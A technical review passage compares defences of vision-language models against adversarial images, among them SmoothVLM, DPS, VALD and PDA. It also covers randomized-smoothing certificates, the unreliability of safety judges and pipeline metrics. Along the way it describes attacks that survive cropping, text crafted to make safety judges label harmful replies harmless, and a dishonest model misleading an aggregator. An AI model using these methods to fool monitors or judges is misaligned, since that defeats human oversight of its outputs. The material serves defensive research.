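A deployed system wouldn't know what text the attacker wanted. When Kadvil and colleagues rebuilt SmoothVLM as a baseline for their own defence, they instead had the language model check whether each masked copy's caption meant the same as the unmasked image's caption. This version can return a wrong caption even when the majority vote is right, because it picks at random from the majority group. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog is captioned "a fire hydrant". Of ten masked copies, three are also captioned as a hydrant, five as a dog, one as a cat and one as a horse. The majority group contains the seven captions that disagree with the hydrant, so the system returns the dog only five times in seven.

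Sun and colleagues tested 300 images whose patches had worked on the undefended VLM. With ten copies, fewer than 5% of the attacks still succeeded. Recovering the original content was harder, and reported recovery rates ranged from 67.3% to 95.0%. They derived a formula for the probability that the vote succeeds, but the formula assumes that masking enough of a patch disables it.

Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM against an attacker who knew about the masking, and very few of those attacks succeeded. They explain this partly by speed, because allowing for random masks would make an already slow attack at least ten times slower. Such an attack would still be possible. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to attacks that spread small changes over the whole image, the kind that a perturbation budget describes.

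### DPS: a second look at the whole image

Masking also damages clean images, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*. Their system, DPS, makes three crops of the image. The VLM describes each crop and answers the question from it. It then answers again from the full image, using these texts as hints, rather than taking a vote among the crop answers.

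Zhou and colleagues think this works because an attack leaves a VLM less certain of its answer and easier to correct. In their examples, a correct hint helped the VLM, but warning it about an attack did not.

The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded on misleading images, and the score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of clean images (both out of 100). The MM-Vet scores in the last column are for DPS with an additional language-model safety check:

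| VLM | Attacks succeeding, SmoothVLM | Attacks succeeding, DPS | MM-Vet, no defence | MM-Vet, SmoothVLM | MM-Vet, DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91 | 31 | 57.3 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 39 | 69.3 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88 | 39 | 68.8 | 53.1 | 67.8 |

SmoothVLM lost 10 to 17 points on clean images, while DPS lost at most 2.5. All the attacks in the test had succeeded against the undefended VLM, so DPS stopped between 61% and 69% of them. The paper's headline average reduction of 76.3% also includes jailbreaks.

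DPS was well suited to most of these misleading images because they had false text written on them, which it could crop out. GPT-4o-mini made one of the three crops by locating the text and keeping the rest of the image. On one dataset of such images, this crop alone reduced attack success to 31% for Qwen-VL-Plus, and all three crops together reduced it to 30%. These results provide little evidence about how well DPS would work against a perturbation that covers every pixel.

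*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports worse results for DPS. With DPS in place, 58 to 83% of attacks still succeeded on MiniGPT-4, the model for which the attackers had prepared the images, and 7 to 56% succeeded on InstructBLIP. On one of the datasets, only 8 to 11% of attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded after JPEG compression or a random rotation. A likely reason for DPS's weaker results is that its last step sends the attacked image back to the VLM, and a small VLM may not give the hints enough weight.

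### How VALD works

VALD, from Kadvil and colleagues, keeps the image away from the model that makes the final decision. It works in four stages:

1. A program makes $K$ changed copies of the image $x$ by light cropping, pixel masking, blurring and JPEG compression. The VLM's own vision encoder turns the original and the copies into numerical vectors (embeddings), and the program compares them. If they are similar enough, the system treats the image as clean and returns the VLM's ordinary caption.
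2. Otherwise, the VLM captions the original and all the copies, which gives $K+1$ readings.
3. A second program measures how much the captions differ in meaning. If they agree closely, the system returns the original caption.
4. If they don't, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, reads all the captions and writes a new one without the image.

In the experiments, $K$ was 10. If $z$ is the encoder's output and $T_k(x)$ the $k$-th copy, the first check treats the image as clean when

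$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}\big(z(x), z(T_k(x))\big) \ge \tau.$$

Kadvil and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 5% of clean images fail the check. This requires clean images but no examples of attacks.

For the second check, a small text model turns each caption $r_i$ into a vector $V_i$. The program calculates the similarity of every pair of captions and divides each row of similarities by its total:

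$$S_{i,j} = \frac{V_i \cdot V_j}{|V_i||V_j|}, \qquad Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_m |S_{i,m}|}.$$

$Q_i$ describes how caption $i$ relates to the whole set. The program then compares these rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical rows and grows as they differ:

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

If any $D_{i,j}$ exceeds a second threshold, the captions go to the language model.

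### A dog and a fire hydrant

In one of Kadvil and colleagues' examples, an attack makes LLaVA describe a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. A simplified version, with invented numbers, uses only two changed copies of the image. Their embeddings have similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 to the original. The mean, 0.75, is below the threshold of 0.90, so the image fails the first check.

The VLM then captions the original as a hydrant ($r_0$) and both copies as a dog ($r_1$ and $r_2$). Suppose the hydrant caption has a similarity of 0.2 to each dog caption, and the dog captions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other:

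$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing each row by its total gives $Q_0 = (0.714, 0.143, 0.143)$ and $Q_1 = (0.095, 0.476, 0.429)$. The divergence $D_{0,1}$ is 1.11, while the divergence between the two dog captions is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.1, the second check fails too, and the captions go to Gemma.

Gemma's prompt identifies the caption from the original image and includes a warning that an attack may have affected it. The model lists the objects and details in each caption, keeps those that recur, and drops any that appear only in the original caption. In effect, it takes a vote on each detail rather than on whole captions. If one dog caption mentions grass and the other a frisbee, the model may have to decide whether either detail has enough support.

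If the attack had put a hydrant in all three captions, with similarities of 0.9, the largest divergence would have been 0.004. The second check would have passed, and the system would have returned the hydrant.

A small factual change could also pass the checks. "The clock shows twenty to ten" and "the clock shows twenty past ten" are nearly the same sentence, so a text model may give them very similar vectors. Kadvil and colleagues consider most of the attacks their checks missed to have failed, because the captions hardly changed. But changing one word about the clock is enough to change the answer to the van question.

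### How much does merging add?

The main test used 1,000 photographs and three small VLMs. MF-ii and MixAttack had access to the vision encoder, while M-Attack is a black-box attack. Kadvil and colleagues scored each caption by its similarity in meaning to a human-written one. They also tested SmoothVLM with VALD's transformations in place of masking:

| VLM | Attack | No defence | SmoothVLM | SmoothVLM, VALD's transformations | VALD |
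|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | MF-ii | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MF-ii | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.711 |

VALD almost fully restored LLaVA's captions under MF-ii, but merging contributed only about 3% of the gain. SmoothVLM raised the score by 0.411, changing the transformations added 0.024, and replacing the vote with merging added 0.013. For MiniGPT-v2, merging added more (0.032) than changing the transformations (0.011).

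Even the 0.013 may not reflect resistance to attacks. Kadvil and colleagues also ran VALD with the checks switched off, so that Gemma merged the captions of every image. This allows a comparison between choosing and merging on clean images, with the same transformations:

| VLM | Clean, choosing | Clean, merging | MF-ii, choosing | MF-ii, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
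| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.712 |

Merging helped about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. It seems to improve captions in general, perhaps because it removes incidental details that the human-written captions also leave out. Most of the defence therefore comes from giving the VLM changed images and discarding the odd outputs, and a simple vote can also discard those outputs.

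VALD also scored higher than FARE, the encoder trained on adversarial images. Under MF-ii, LLaVA with FARE scored 0.570. That comparison used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the budget in FARE's training. At 8/255 the gap was smaller, with 0.617 for FARE and 0.726 for VALD.

### Detection and running time

The two checks together recognised 93.0 to 96.0% of clean images, depending on the VLM, and flagged 91.2 to 99.9% of attacked ones. When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of the flagged images were really attacked. A false alarm mainly adds time, because merging doesn't make clean captions worse. The thresholds also have to suit the images, because the checks flagged more clean images when the thresholds had been set on a different dataset.

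LLaVA took 1.8 seconds to caption an image without a defence. VALD took 1.9 seconds when the image passed the first check and 22.9 seconds when it went through all four stages. In a full run, captioning the copies took 18.0 seconds and merging took 2.8. VALD averaged 3.8 seconds when 95% of the images were clean, while SmoothVLM took 52.7 seconds for every image.

### When the false content survives

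M-Attack tests the central assumption directly because its developers designed it to survive cropping. The table gives LLaVA's caption scores when VALD used only one kind of transformation:

| Transformation | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| Cropping only | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.359 |
| Masking only | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| Blurring only | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.707 |
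| VALD's mixture | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

Cropping worked well against the first two attacks but had no effect on M-Attack. Every row used the same language model, which could not recover the right content when every crop contained the same false content.

Blurring alone did better than the mixture against all three attacks. Under M-Attack, the crops in the mixture probably contributed false captions. Kadvil and colleagues still prefer a mixture because the defender doesn't know which transformation an attacker has prepared for. That is sensible, but the mixture will include some useless readings, and the system works only if the others outweigh them.

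Against M-Attack, the score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that a repeated error stops looking like an outlier once enough captions contain it. But the proportion of false captions should matter more than their number, so the drop may also depend on which transformations produced the two extra copies. At a larger perturbation budget of 24/255, the original SmoothVLM scored higher than VALD under M-Attack (0.648 versus 0.623).

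Merging can also fail without such a specialised attack. The researchers added heavy noise to a photograph of two motorcycles, and the VLM reported a third motorcycle in most of the changed copies. Gemma's final caption described three motorcycles of different sizes in a row and expressed no doubt. Its explanation mentioned that the captions disagreed about the number, but it chose "three" because that occurred more often, and it suggested that cropping might explain the captions that correctly gave two.

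A verifier that could read the image could have recounted the motorcycles, although the noise might have misled it too. Cross-checking with other vision models, as ORCA does, would help only if those models didn't make the same mistake.

### PDA: changing the question

*PDA* varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. In the full version for VQA, a language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three smaller questions. The VLM answers all fifteen using the same attacked image. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results gives the final answer.

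For the van, one group might ask what time loading must end according to the sign, what time the clock shows, and whether the minute hand is on the right half of the clock face. If the attack changed only the VLM's answer to the original yes/no question, the language model could recover "no" from these answers. If it changed how the VLM perceives the hands, all fifteen answers could be consistent with a time of twenty to ten.

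The main tests used a white-box attack with a budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B (in per cent) on VQA-v2 and on ImageNet-D, which tests the recognition of objects in synthetic images. SemanticSmooth is an earlier text-only defence, which here voted over ten paraphrases:

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
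| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrases | 85.0 | 45.2 | 63.8 | 27.6 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

PDA recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the attack removed on VQA-v2, without lowering accuracy on clean images. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 87.9% and raised accuracy on attacked images from 59.3% to 78.7%.

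On ImageNet-D, PDA also raised clean accuracy by 13.3 points, so some of the 32-point gain under attack is a general improvement in recognising objects. The gains for commercial models may also be partly general improvement. On images prepared against LLaVA, PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy on VQA-v2 from 81% to 90%, but without GPT-5's clean accuracy we cannot tell how much damage the attack had done.

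Captioning improved much less. LLaVA scored 0.858 on clean images and 0.753 on attacked ones. PDA raised the attacked score to 0.774, while FARE reached 0.806. PDA corrects captions as little as possible, so a false detail remains if the VLM is unsure about it.

### Which changes to the question help?

Asking the same question several times and voting raised attacked accuracy on VQA-v2 only from 45% to 49%. SemanticSmooth's ten paraphrases added less than a point. An attack therefore seems to survive repetition and mild rewording. The three cheaper versions of PDA change more:

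- PDA-PV replaces the answer options with logically equivalent ones and takes a vote. For "t-shirt or jeans?" it might offer "upper body wear or lower body wear".
- PDA-RDA has the VLM answer five paraphrases with short rationales, and a language model reads them all and decides.
- PDA-RJV does the same, but the language model judges each answer separately before a vote.

The accuracies below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B under attack (in per cent), and the running times are for the 13B model:

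| Version | VQA-v2 | ImageNet-D | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.2 | 26.8 | 4.5 |
| PDA-PV | 58.4 | 57.0 | 5.5 |
| PDA-RDA | 61.2 | 45.8 | 6.0 |
| PDA-RJV | 65.2 | 49.0 | 10.5 |

The full version took 15.5 seconds. On VQA-v2, judging the answers separately worked better than having a language model read them all together. On ImageNet-D, a plain vote over different pairs of options, with no rationales for a language model to weigh, did best. Increasing the number of paraphrases from three to nine did not consistently help.

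A weak language model can lower accuracy more than the attack does. In one comparison, the VLM Ovis2 scored 88.0% on attacked VQA-v2 images without a defence. It scored between 89.2% and 90.0% with three different language models in the PDA pipeline, but only 61.2% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Simple changes to the image worked nearly as well as PDA. PDA raised LLaVA's attacked accuracy on VQA-v2 from 45% to 75%, while JPEG compression alone raised it to 68% and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. Combining random image changes with PDA reached 80%, so varying the image and varying the question seem to correct partly different errors. The attacker had not prepared for the compression or the random changes, so those figures may overstate how well they work.

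### Has anyone attacked the whole defence?

The published tests of VALD don't include such an attacker. Kadvil and colleagues ran all three attacks in their standard form. M-Attack's standard form accounts for cropping, but not for VALD's other transformations, its two checks or its language model. VALD's checks and its merging step also both depend on the transformations disrupting the false content. If an image's false content survived every transformation, the image could pass the first check, and VALD would then return the undefended VLM's caption without using the language model.

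PDA faced a stronger test. The attacker knew that the system would reword and split the question, and prepared images that should work on average over many possible versions. The table gives accuracy with PDA under these attacks and under the ordinary one (in per cent):

| Attack | VQA-v2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 2/255 | 75 | 57 |
| Ordinary, budget 8/255 | 72 | 54 |
| Prepared for rewording | 72 | 53 |
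| Prepared for splitting | 70 | 55 |
| Prepared for both | 74 | 54 |

PDA lost at most 5 points, which is better evidence than exists for VALD. But the attack prepared for both steps was the weakest of the three on VQA-v2, when it should have been at least as strong as the others. That suggests the search stopped well short of the most damaging image. The averaging also covers only the rewording and the splitting. *PDA* doesn't explain how the attacker accounted for the language model that combines the smaller answers, and doesn't test an attacker who tries to make those answers agree on the same false detail.

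## Can the robustness of a combined answer be proved?

Tests like those in *PDA* can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size can change the answer, however much the attacker knows.

The main method that scales to large models is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For an image classifier it works as follows:

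1. A program makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The classifier labels each noisy copy.
3. The system returns the commonest label.

SmoothVLM's vote over masked copies is similar, but with normally distributed noise the worst possible effect of an attack has an exact formula.

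### Why a small change cannot flip the vote

Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image. The system adds its noise afterwards, so the noisy copies scatter around a slightly different point. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions of copies overlap almost completely, so the share of copies that receive each label can't change much, even if the classifier is erratic on individual images.

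Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that receive label A. Among all classifiers with that share, the one that loses most divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. No classifier can do worse. With two classes, A therefore keeps its majority against every perturbation smaller than

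$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}),$$

where $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower bound on A's share. $R$ is the certified radius. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the bound is 0.90, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.28$ and the radius is 0.32. A perturbation of half that size could lower A's share from 90% to 74% at worst.

The system has to estimate the share from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to bound its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. A small sample limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. At the same confidence and with $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is 0.38 for 100 unanimous copies, 0.62 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 100,000.

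An attacker can still do some harm inside the radius by making the system abstain more often. The system abstains when the sampled vote is too close, which becomes more likely when a perturbation brings A's share down near one half.

### How large is a radius of 0.32?

The radius limits the total change to the image, whereas a perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of 81 steps out of 255 to one value, or 8 steps to each of about 100 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with a budget of 8/255 the perturbation's size can reach

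$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

which is 38 times the certified radius. To keep every such perturbation inside the radius, the budget would have to be about 0.2/255, less than a single step. The certificate in this example therefore doesn't cover the full-budget attacks described in the earlier sections.

More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy images and evaluated the smoothed versions on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1.00$, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was right with a radius of at least 3. Larger images tolerate more noise, but the total size of a perturbation that changes every pixel also grows with the size of the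 image.

### Certifying what a VLM writes

A VLM can phrase one answer in many ways, so counting identical replies would be nearly useless. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add an oracle, a verifier that sorts each reply into a class. They add noise only to the image and keep the question fixed. In their experiments, the oracle is a language model that labels each reply harmful or harmless. They also describe a version for fixed lists of robot commands, and one for free answers in which the oracle checks whether each new reply means the same as an earlier one and, if so, counts them together.

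The harmful/harmless version would not help with the van question, because "the van may load" is harmless even when it is false. Grouping equivalent answers would suit the question better, but Seferis and colleagues did not test that version. A yes/no question may not need an oracle, since the VLM can reply with one word and a program can count the replies.

The experiments paired harmful requests with an image and used LLaVA 1.6 as the VLM, Gemma 2 9B as the oracle and $\sigma = 0.5$. The right outcome was a refusal. Seferis and colleagues mainly wanted to know how few noisy copies would suffice. If nearly all images have a top-class share above 0.7, they estimate that the average radius from $n$ copies, relative to the radius from unlimited copies, is

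$$\frac{R_n}{R_\infty} \approx 1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 3.29 for a 0.1% chance of error. This gives 46% of the ideal radius for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

The measurements came close to the formula's predictions. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and about half of the radius with 10,000. The measurements also came close at two other noise levels and with Llama 3.2. On four A100 processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. For one request, LLaVA mostly complied when the image was noisy, so the system could not certify a refusal.

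Smoothing can in principle cover a whole pipeline. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, and three VLMs and an aggregator could be treated as one classifier, provided that the final output is one of a fixed set of answers. Each noisy copy would go through the whole pipeline, and a program would count the final answers. If the change to the image is within the radius, the certificate would hold even when the image misleads all three VLMs or makes one of them write something that misleads the aggregator. But this would take many model calls. At WISE's 30 or so calls per problem, 1,000 noisy copies would take about 30,000. Seferis and colleagues tested only one VLM at a time, with one oracle.

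### What if the oracle makes mistakes?

By the same argument, the oracle's majority label is stable within the radius no matter how often the oracle is wrong. For example, an oracle that labelled every reply harmless would be perfectly stable. The oracle's errors matter when the certificate is meant to show that most of the replies really are harmless.

Seferis and colleagues prove a result about this. Let $q$ be the share of replies that the oracle labels harmless and $p$ the share that really are. If the oracle mislabels the same share $\varepsilon$ of harmful and harmless replies, then

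$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The same formula turns a lower bound on $q$ into a lower bound on $p$. With $q = 0.90$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $p$ is 0.944 and the radius rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The radius rises because most replies are harmless, so the oracle wrongly flags more harmless replies than it misses harmful ones. If $\varepsilon$ is unknown but below 0.5, a second theorem shows that $q$ itself is a lower bound on $p$, and the radius stays at 0.32.

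A more cautious rule would subtract 0.05 from 0.90 as an allowance for oracle error. That gives 0.85 and cuts the radius to 0.26. The theorem does not require this subtraction, and its own correction goes the other way. But the theorem depends on equal error rates. If $a$ is the share of harmful replies that the oracle labels harmless and $b$ is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful, the general formula is

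$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b},$$

as long as $a + b < 1$. The table applies it to $q = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Oracle's errors | Share really harmless | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.32 |
| 5% of each kind of reply | 0.944 | 0.40 |
| 5% of harmful replies pass as harmless | 0.895 | 0.31 |
| A third of harmful replies pass as harmless | 0.850 | 0.26 |
| Half of harmful replies pass as harmless | 0.800 | 0.21 |

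The 0.05 allowance is therefore exact when the oracle passes harmful replies amounting to 5% of all replies and makes no other errors. It is a sensible precaution against one-sided errors, but it is too small for an oracle that misses half of the harmful replies.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which could easily hide the hands of a small clock. If the VLM then misreads most of the noisy copies as twenty to ten, the system certifies the wrong time. The certified radius is measured from the image the system receives, so if an attacker has already moved that image by more than the radius, the system may certify the attacker's false answer.

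Stickers and writing on the image usually change far more than the radius allows, and the certificate does not cover changes to the text. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for image and text don't add up to a joint one when an attacker changes both. Suppose the top label has a share of 90%, and the text certificate guarantees that changing a few words leaves it at least 70%. An image change of size 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves it at least 61%. Either change alone is safe, but applying the image formula after the text change guarantees only 32%.

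Delattre and colleagues instead calculate the joint worst case for a limited number of changed tokens and a limited change to the image. They tested this on safety filtering, including cases where a picture and a sentence are each safe alone but harmful together. Their method would help little against a dishonest VLM, which can exceed the token limit by rewriting its whole rationale.

Other methods certify part of the model. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) guarantees that a model's internal features stay similar under attack, but the language model could still turn similar features into different answers. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole process from image to text remains difficult. Smoothing the final label does not require analysing the model's internals, but it certifies only the label, not the wording of the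 reply or its rationale.

### Can a language-model judge meet the condition?

The error condition applies to the replies that the oracle actually reads, and judges' error rates vary a lot with the text. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 text-only replies, half of them harmful. The best judge, WildGuard, missed 2% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones, so its error rates were unequal even without an attack. Rewriting the replies as stories raised another judge's miss rate from 12% to 36%.

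WildGuard labelled every reply harmless when Eiras and colleagues altered the replies to mislead the judges but left the harmful content in place. With such an oracle, $q$ is 1 whatever the true share is, and the system would certify the largest radius its sample size allows. A dishonest VLM could write such misleading text itself, but an attacker who controls only the image would have to make the VLM write it on most noisy copies.

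*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies from language models under attack. Three had overall accuracies of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.59. Their overall error rates are therefore below 0.5, but the second theorem also requires a judge to mislabel harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. A judge that mislabels 41% of each can never label more than 59% of replies harmless. If a system using the judge with 0.59 accuracy found 90% of replies labelled harmless, the two error rates could not be equal, and the theorem would not apply.

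These accuracies are probably too low for a VLM that mostly refuses. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most plain refusals, and refusals are easy to classify. But adding more judges may not help much with the hard cases, because those three judges were right only 17 to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had mislabelled.

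A low error rate on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the condition holds for a particular image. Seferis and colleagues don't report Gemma's error rate on the replies in their study. Labeling a random sample of those replies by hand and estimating the two kinds of error separately would give better support.

### Smoothing a group of agents

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that try to reach agreement. In the main simulation, ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents were connected in a ring. Each held a number between 0 and 1, read its neighbours' numbers and chose a new one, while malicious agents reported false numbers. The defence queried each agent repeatedly with slightly noisy inputs, discarded the extreme replies and averaged the rest. If the first replies varied a lot,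 it queried the agent more times.

The defence reduced the honest agents' average deviation from an attack-free run by about 90%, from 0.1251 to 0.0129. The proof is much narrower than this result suggests. It divides the possible outputs into regions and gives a radius within which an agent's most likely region stays the same. But the agents use a trimmed average, which may fall outside that region.

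Hu and colleagues also argue that errors shrink as they pass through the network, with the error multiplied by $1 - \Phi(r/\sigma)$ at an agent with certified radius $r$. They give this as an approximation without a full proof. The formula can't follow from the certificates, because it halves the error even when $r$ is zero and the agent has no certificate.

The experiments used numbers and positions, with a limit on how far a malicious agent could shift them. A VLM's false rationale has no such limit, and there is no obvious way to add normally distributed noise to a sentence.

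A majority vote gives a simpler guarantee against dishonest VLMs. If the leading answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, changing any $k$ votes cannot alter the result as long as $2k < n_A - n_B$. In a vote of six to one, any two VLMs could have answered dishonestly without changing the result. The guarantee holds only if the VLMs answer separately and the system ignores their rationales.

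## How should the robustness of the whole pipeline be measured?

Certificates cover only small changes, so most of the evidence about a pipeline has to come from tests. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the VLMs' errors from the verifier's. Suppose two pipelines are each right on 45% of questions under the same attack. In the first, at least one VLM gives the right answer on 60% of questions, and the verifier picks a right answer on three quarters of those. In the second, at least one VLM is right on 90% of questions, but the verifier picks a right answer on only half of those. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 60% in the first pipeline and 90% in the second. The first would therefore improve most with VLMs that the attack doesn't mislead on the same questions, and the second with a better verifier.

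### Coverage times selection accuracy

A pipeline that returns one candidate unchanged is right only if some candidate is right and the system selects a right one. Its accuracy $A$ is therefore its coverage $C$ multiplied by its selection accuracy $S$:

$$A = C \times S.$$

Here is an invented case:

| Images | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
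| Attacked | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The attack lowers the pipeline's accuracy by 0.36. With selection accuracy held at 0.90, the fall in coverage accounts for $0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$ of this. The other $0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.09$ comes from worse selection on the questions that are still covered. The split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing selection first attributes 0.135 to selection and 0.225 to coverage, so a paper should state which order it used.

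*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) instead subtracts final accuracy from coverage. The difference, called the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy a perfect verifier would add. In the example, the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.15.

### Questions on which the choice matters

Selection accuracy can make a verifier look better than it is, because any choice is right when all the candidates are right. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) proves a related identity for systems that choose among several models: the gap to ideal selection equals the share of prompts on which the choice matters, multiplied by the error rate on those prompts.

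Suppose that on clean images all the candidates are right on 70% of questions, and some but not all are right on another 20%, which we call contested. If the pipeline's accuracy is 81%, the verifier chooses correctly on 55% of the contested questions (11 of the 20 percentage points). Suppose that under attack all the candidates are right on 30% of questions, another 30% are contested, and accuracy is 45%. Selection accuracy has then fallen from 0.90 (81/90) to 0.75 (45/60), but accuracy on contested questions has fallen only from 55% to 50%. If it had stayed at 55%, the pipeline would have scored 46.5% instead of 45%. Most of the apparent damage to selection came from having fewer questions that every VLM answered correctly.

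Coverage can also mislead because it counts lucky guesses, as Vethiappan and colleagues pointed out. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that extra samples make a right answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, and that recognising it takes an additional signal, such as a test or a proof check.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by two rates, the share of right candidates it accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts. Suppose each candidate is right 60% of the time, independently, and the system returns the first one the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 90% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones, three candidates give a coverage (the chance that at least one candidate is right) of 93.6% and an accuracy of 78.6%. With ten candidates, coverage is almost 100%, but accuracy levels off at 81.8%. If an attack makes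 the verifier accept 60% of wrong candidates, accuracy can't exceed 69.2%, however many candidates the system collects.

### When the aggregator writes a new answer

The product $C \times S$ doesn't work for a merging aggregator, which can be right when every candidate is wrong. Let $k$ be the share of covered questions on which the final answer is right, and $g$ the same share for uncovered questions. Then

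$$A = C\,k + (1-C)\,g.$$

With $C = 0.60$, $k = 0.70$ and $g = 0.075$, accuracy is again 0.45, of which 0.03 comes from answers that no candidate gave. Another useful measure is the number of questions on which every candidate was right but the aggregator wrote a wrong answer, since a vote can't make that error.

A single right-or-wrong mark loses too much information about captions and long answers. A better test counts how many true statements the aggregator kept, how many false ones it removed, and how many false ones it added.

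### What to compare the pipeline with

Each of these comparisons should use the same questions, on both clean and attacked images:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Best single VLM | Whether combining models helps at all |
| Majority vote over the same candidates | What the verifier adds to counting |
| Verifier without the image | What the verifier gains or loses by receiving the image |
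| Verifier with a blank image | Whether that effect depends on the picture's content |
| Ideal selection | How much a better verifier could add |
| Another method at equal computing cost | Whether the verifier is worth its cost |

The best single VLM should be chosen using separate questions, because the highest of several scores on the test questions is partly luck. The VLM that is strongest on clean images may also be weak under attack. A blank image is a useful control because it keeps the input format the same, but it has to leave the candidates intact, which the blank tiles in *VisionQ* do not.

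Comparisons should use equal compute, because the compute used by a verifier could have generated more candidates. WISE makes about 30 calls per problem, so a fair baseline is a vote over about 30 VLM replies, adjusted for the size of each model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verifier calls on the same candidate aren't independent, so five approvals may be little better than one.

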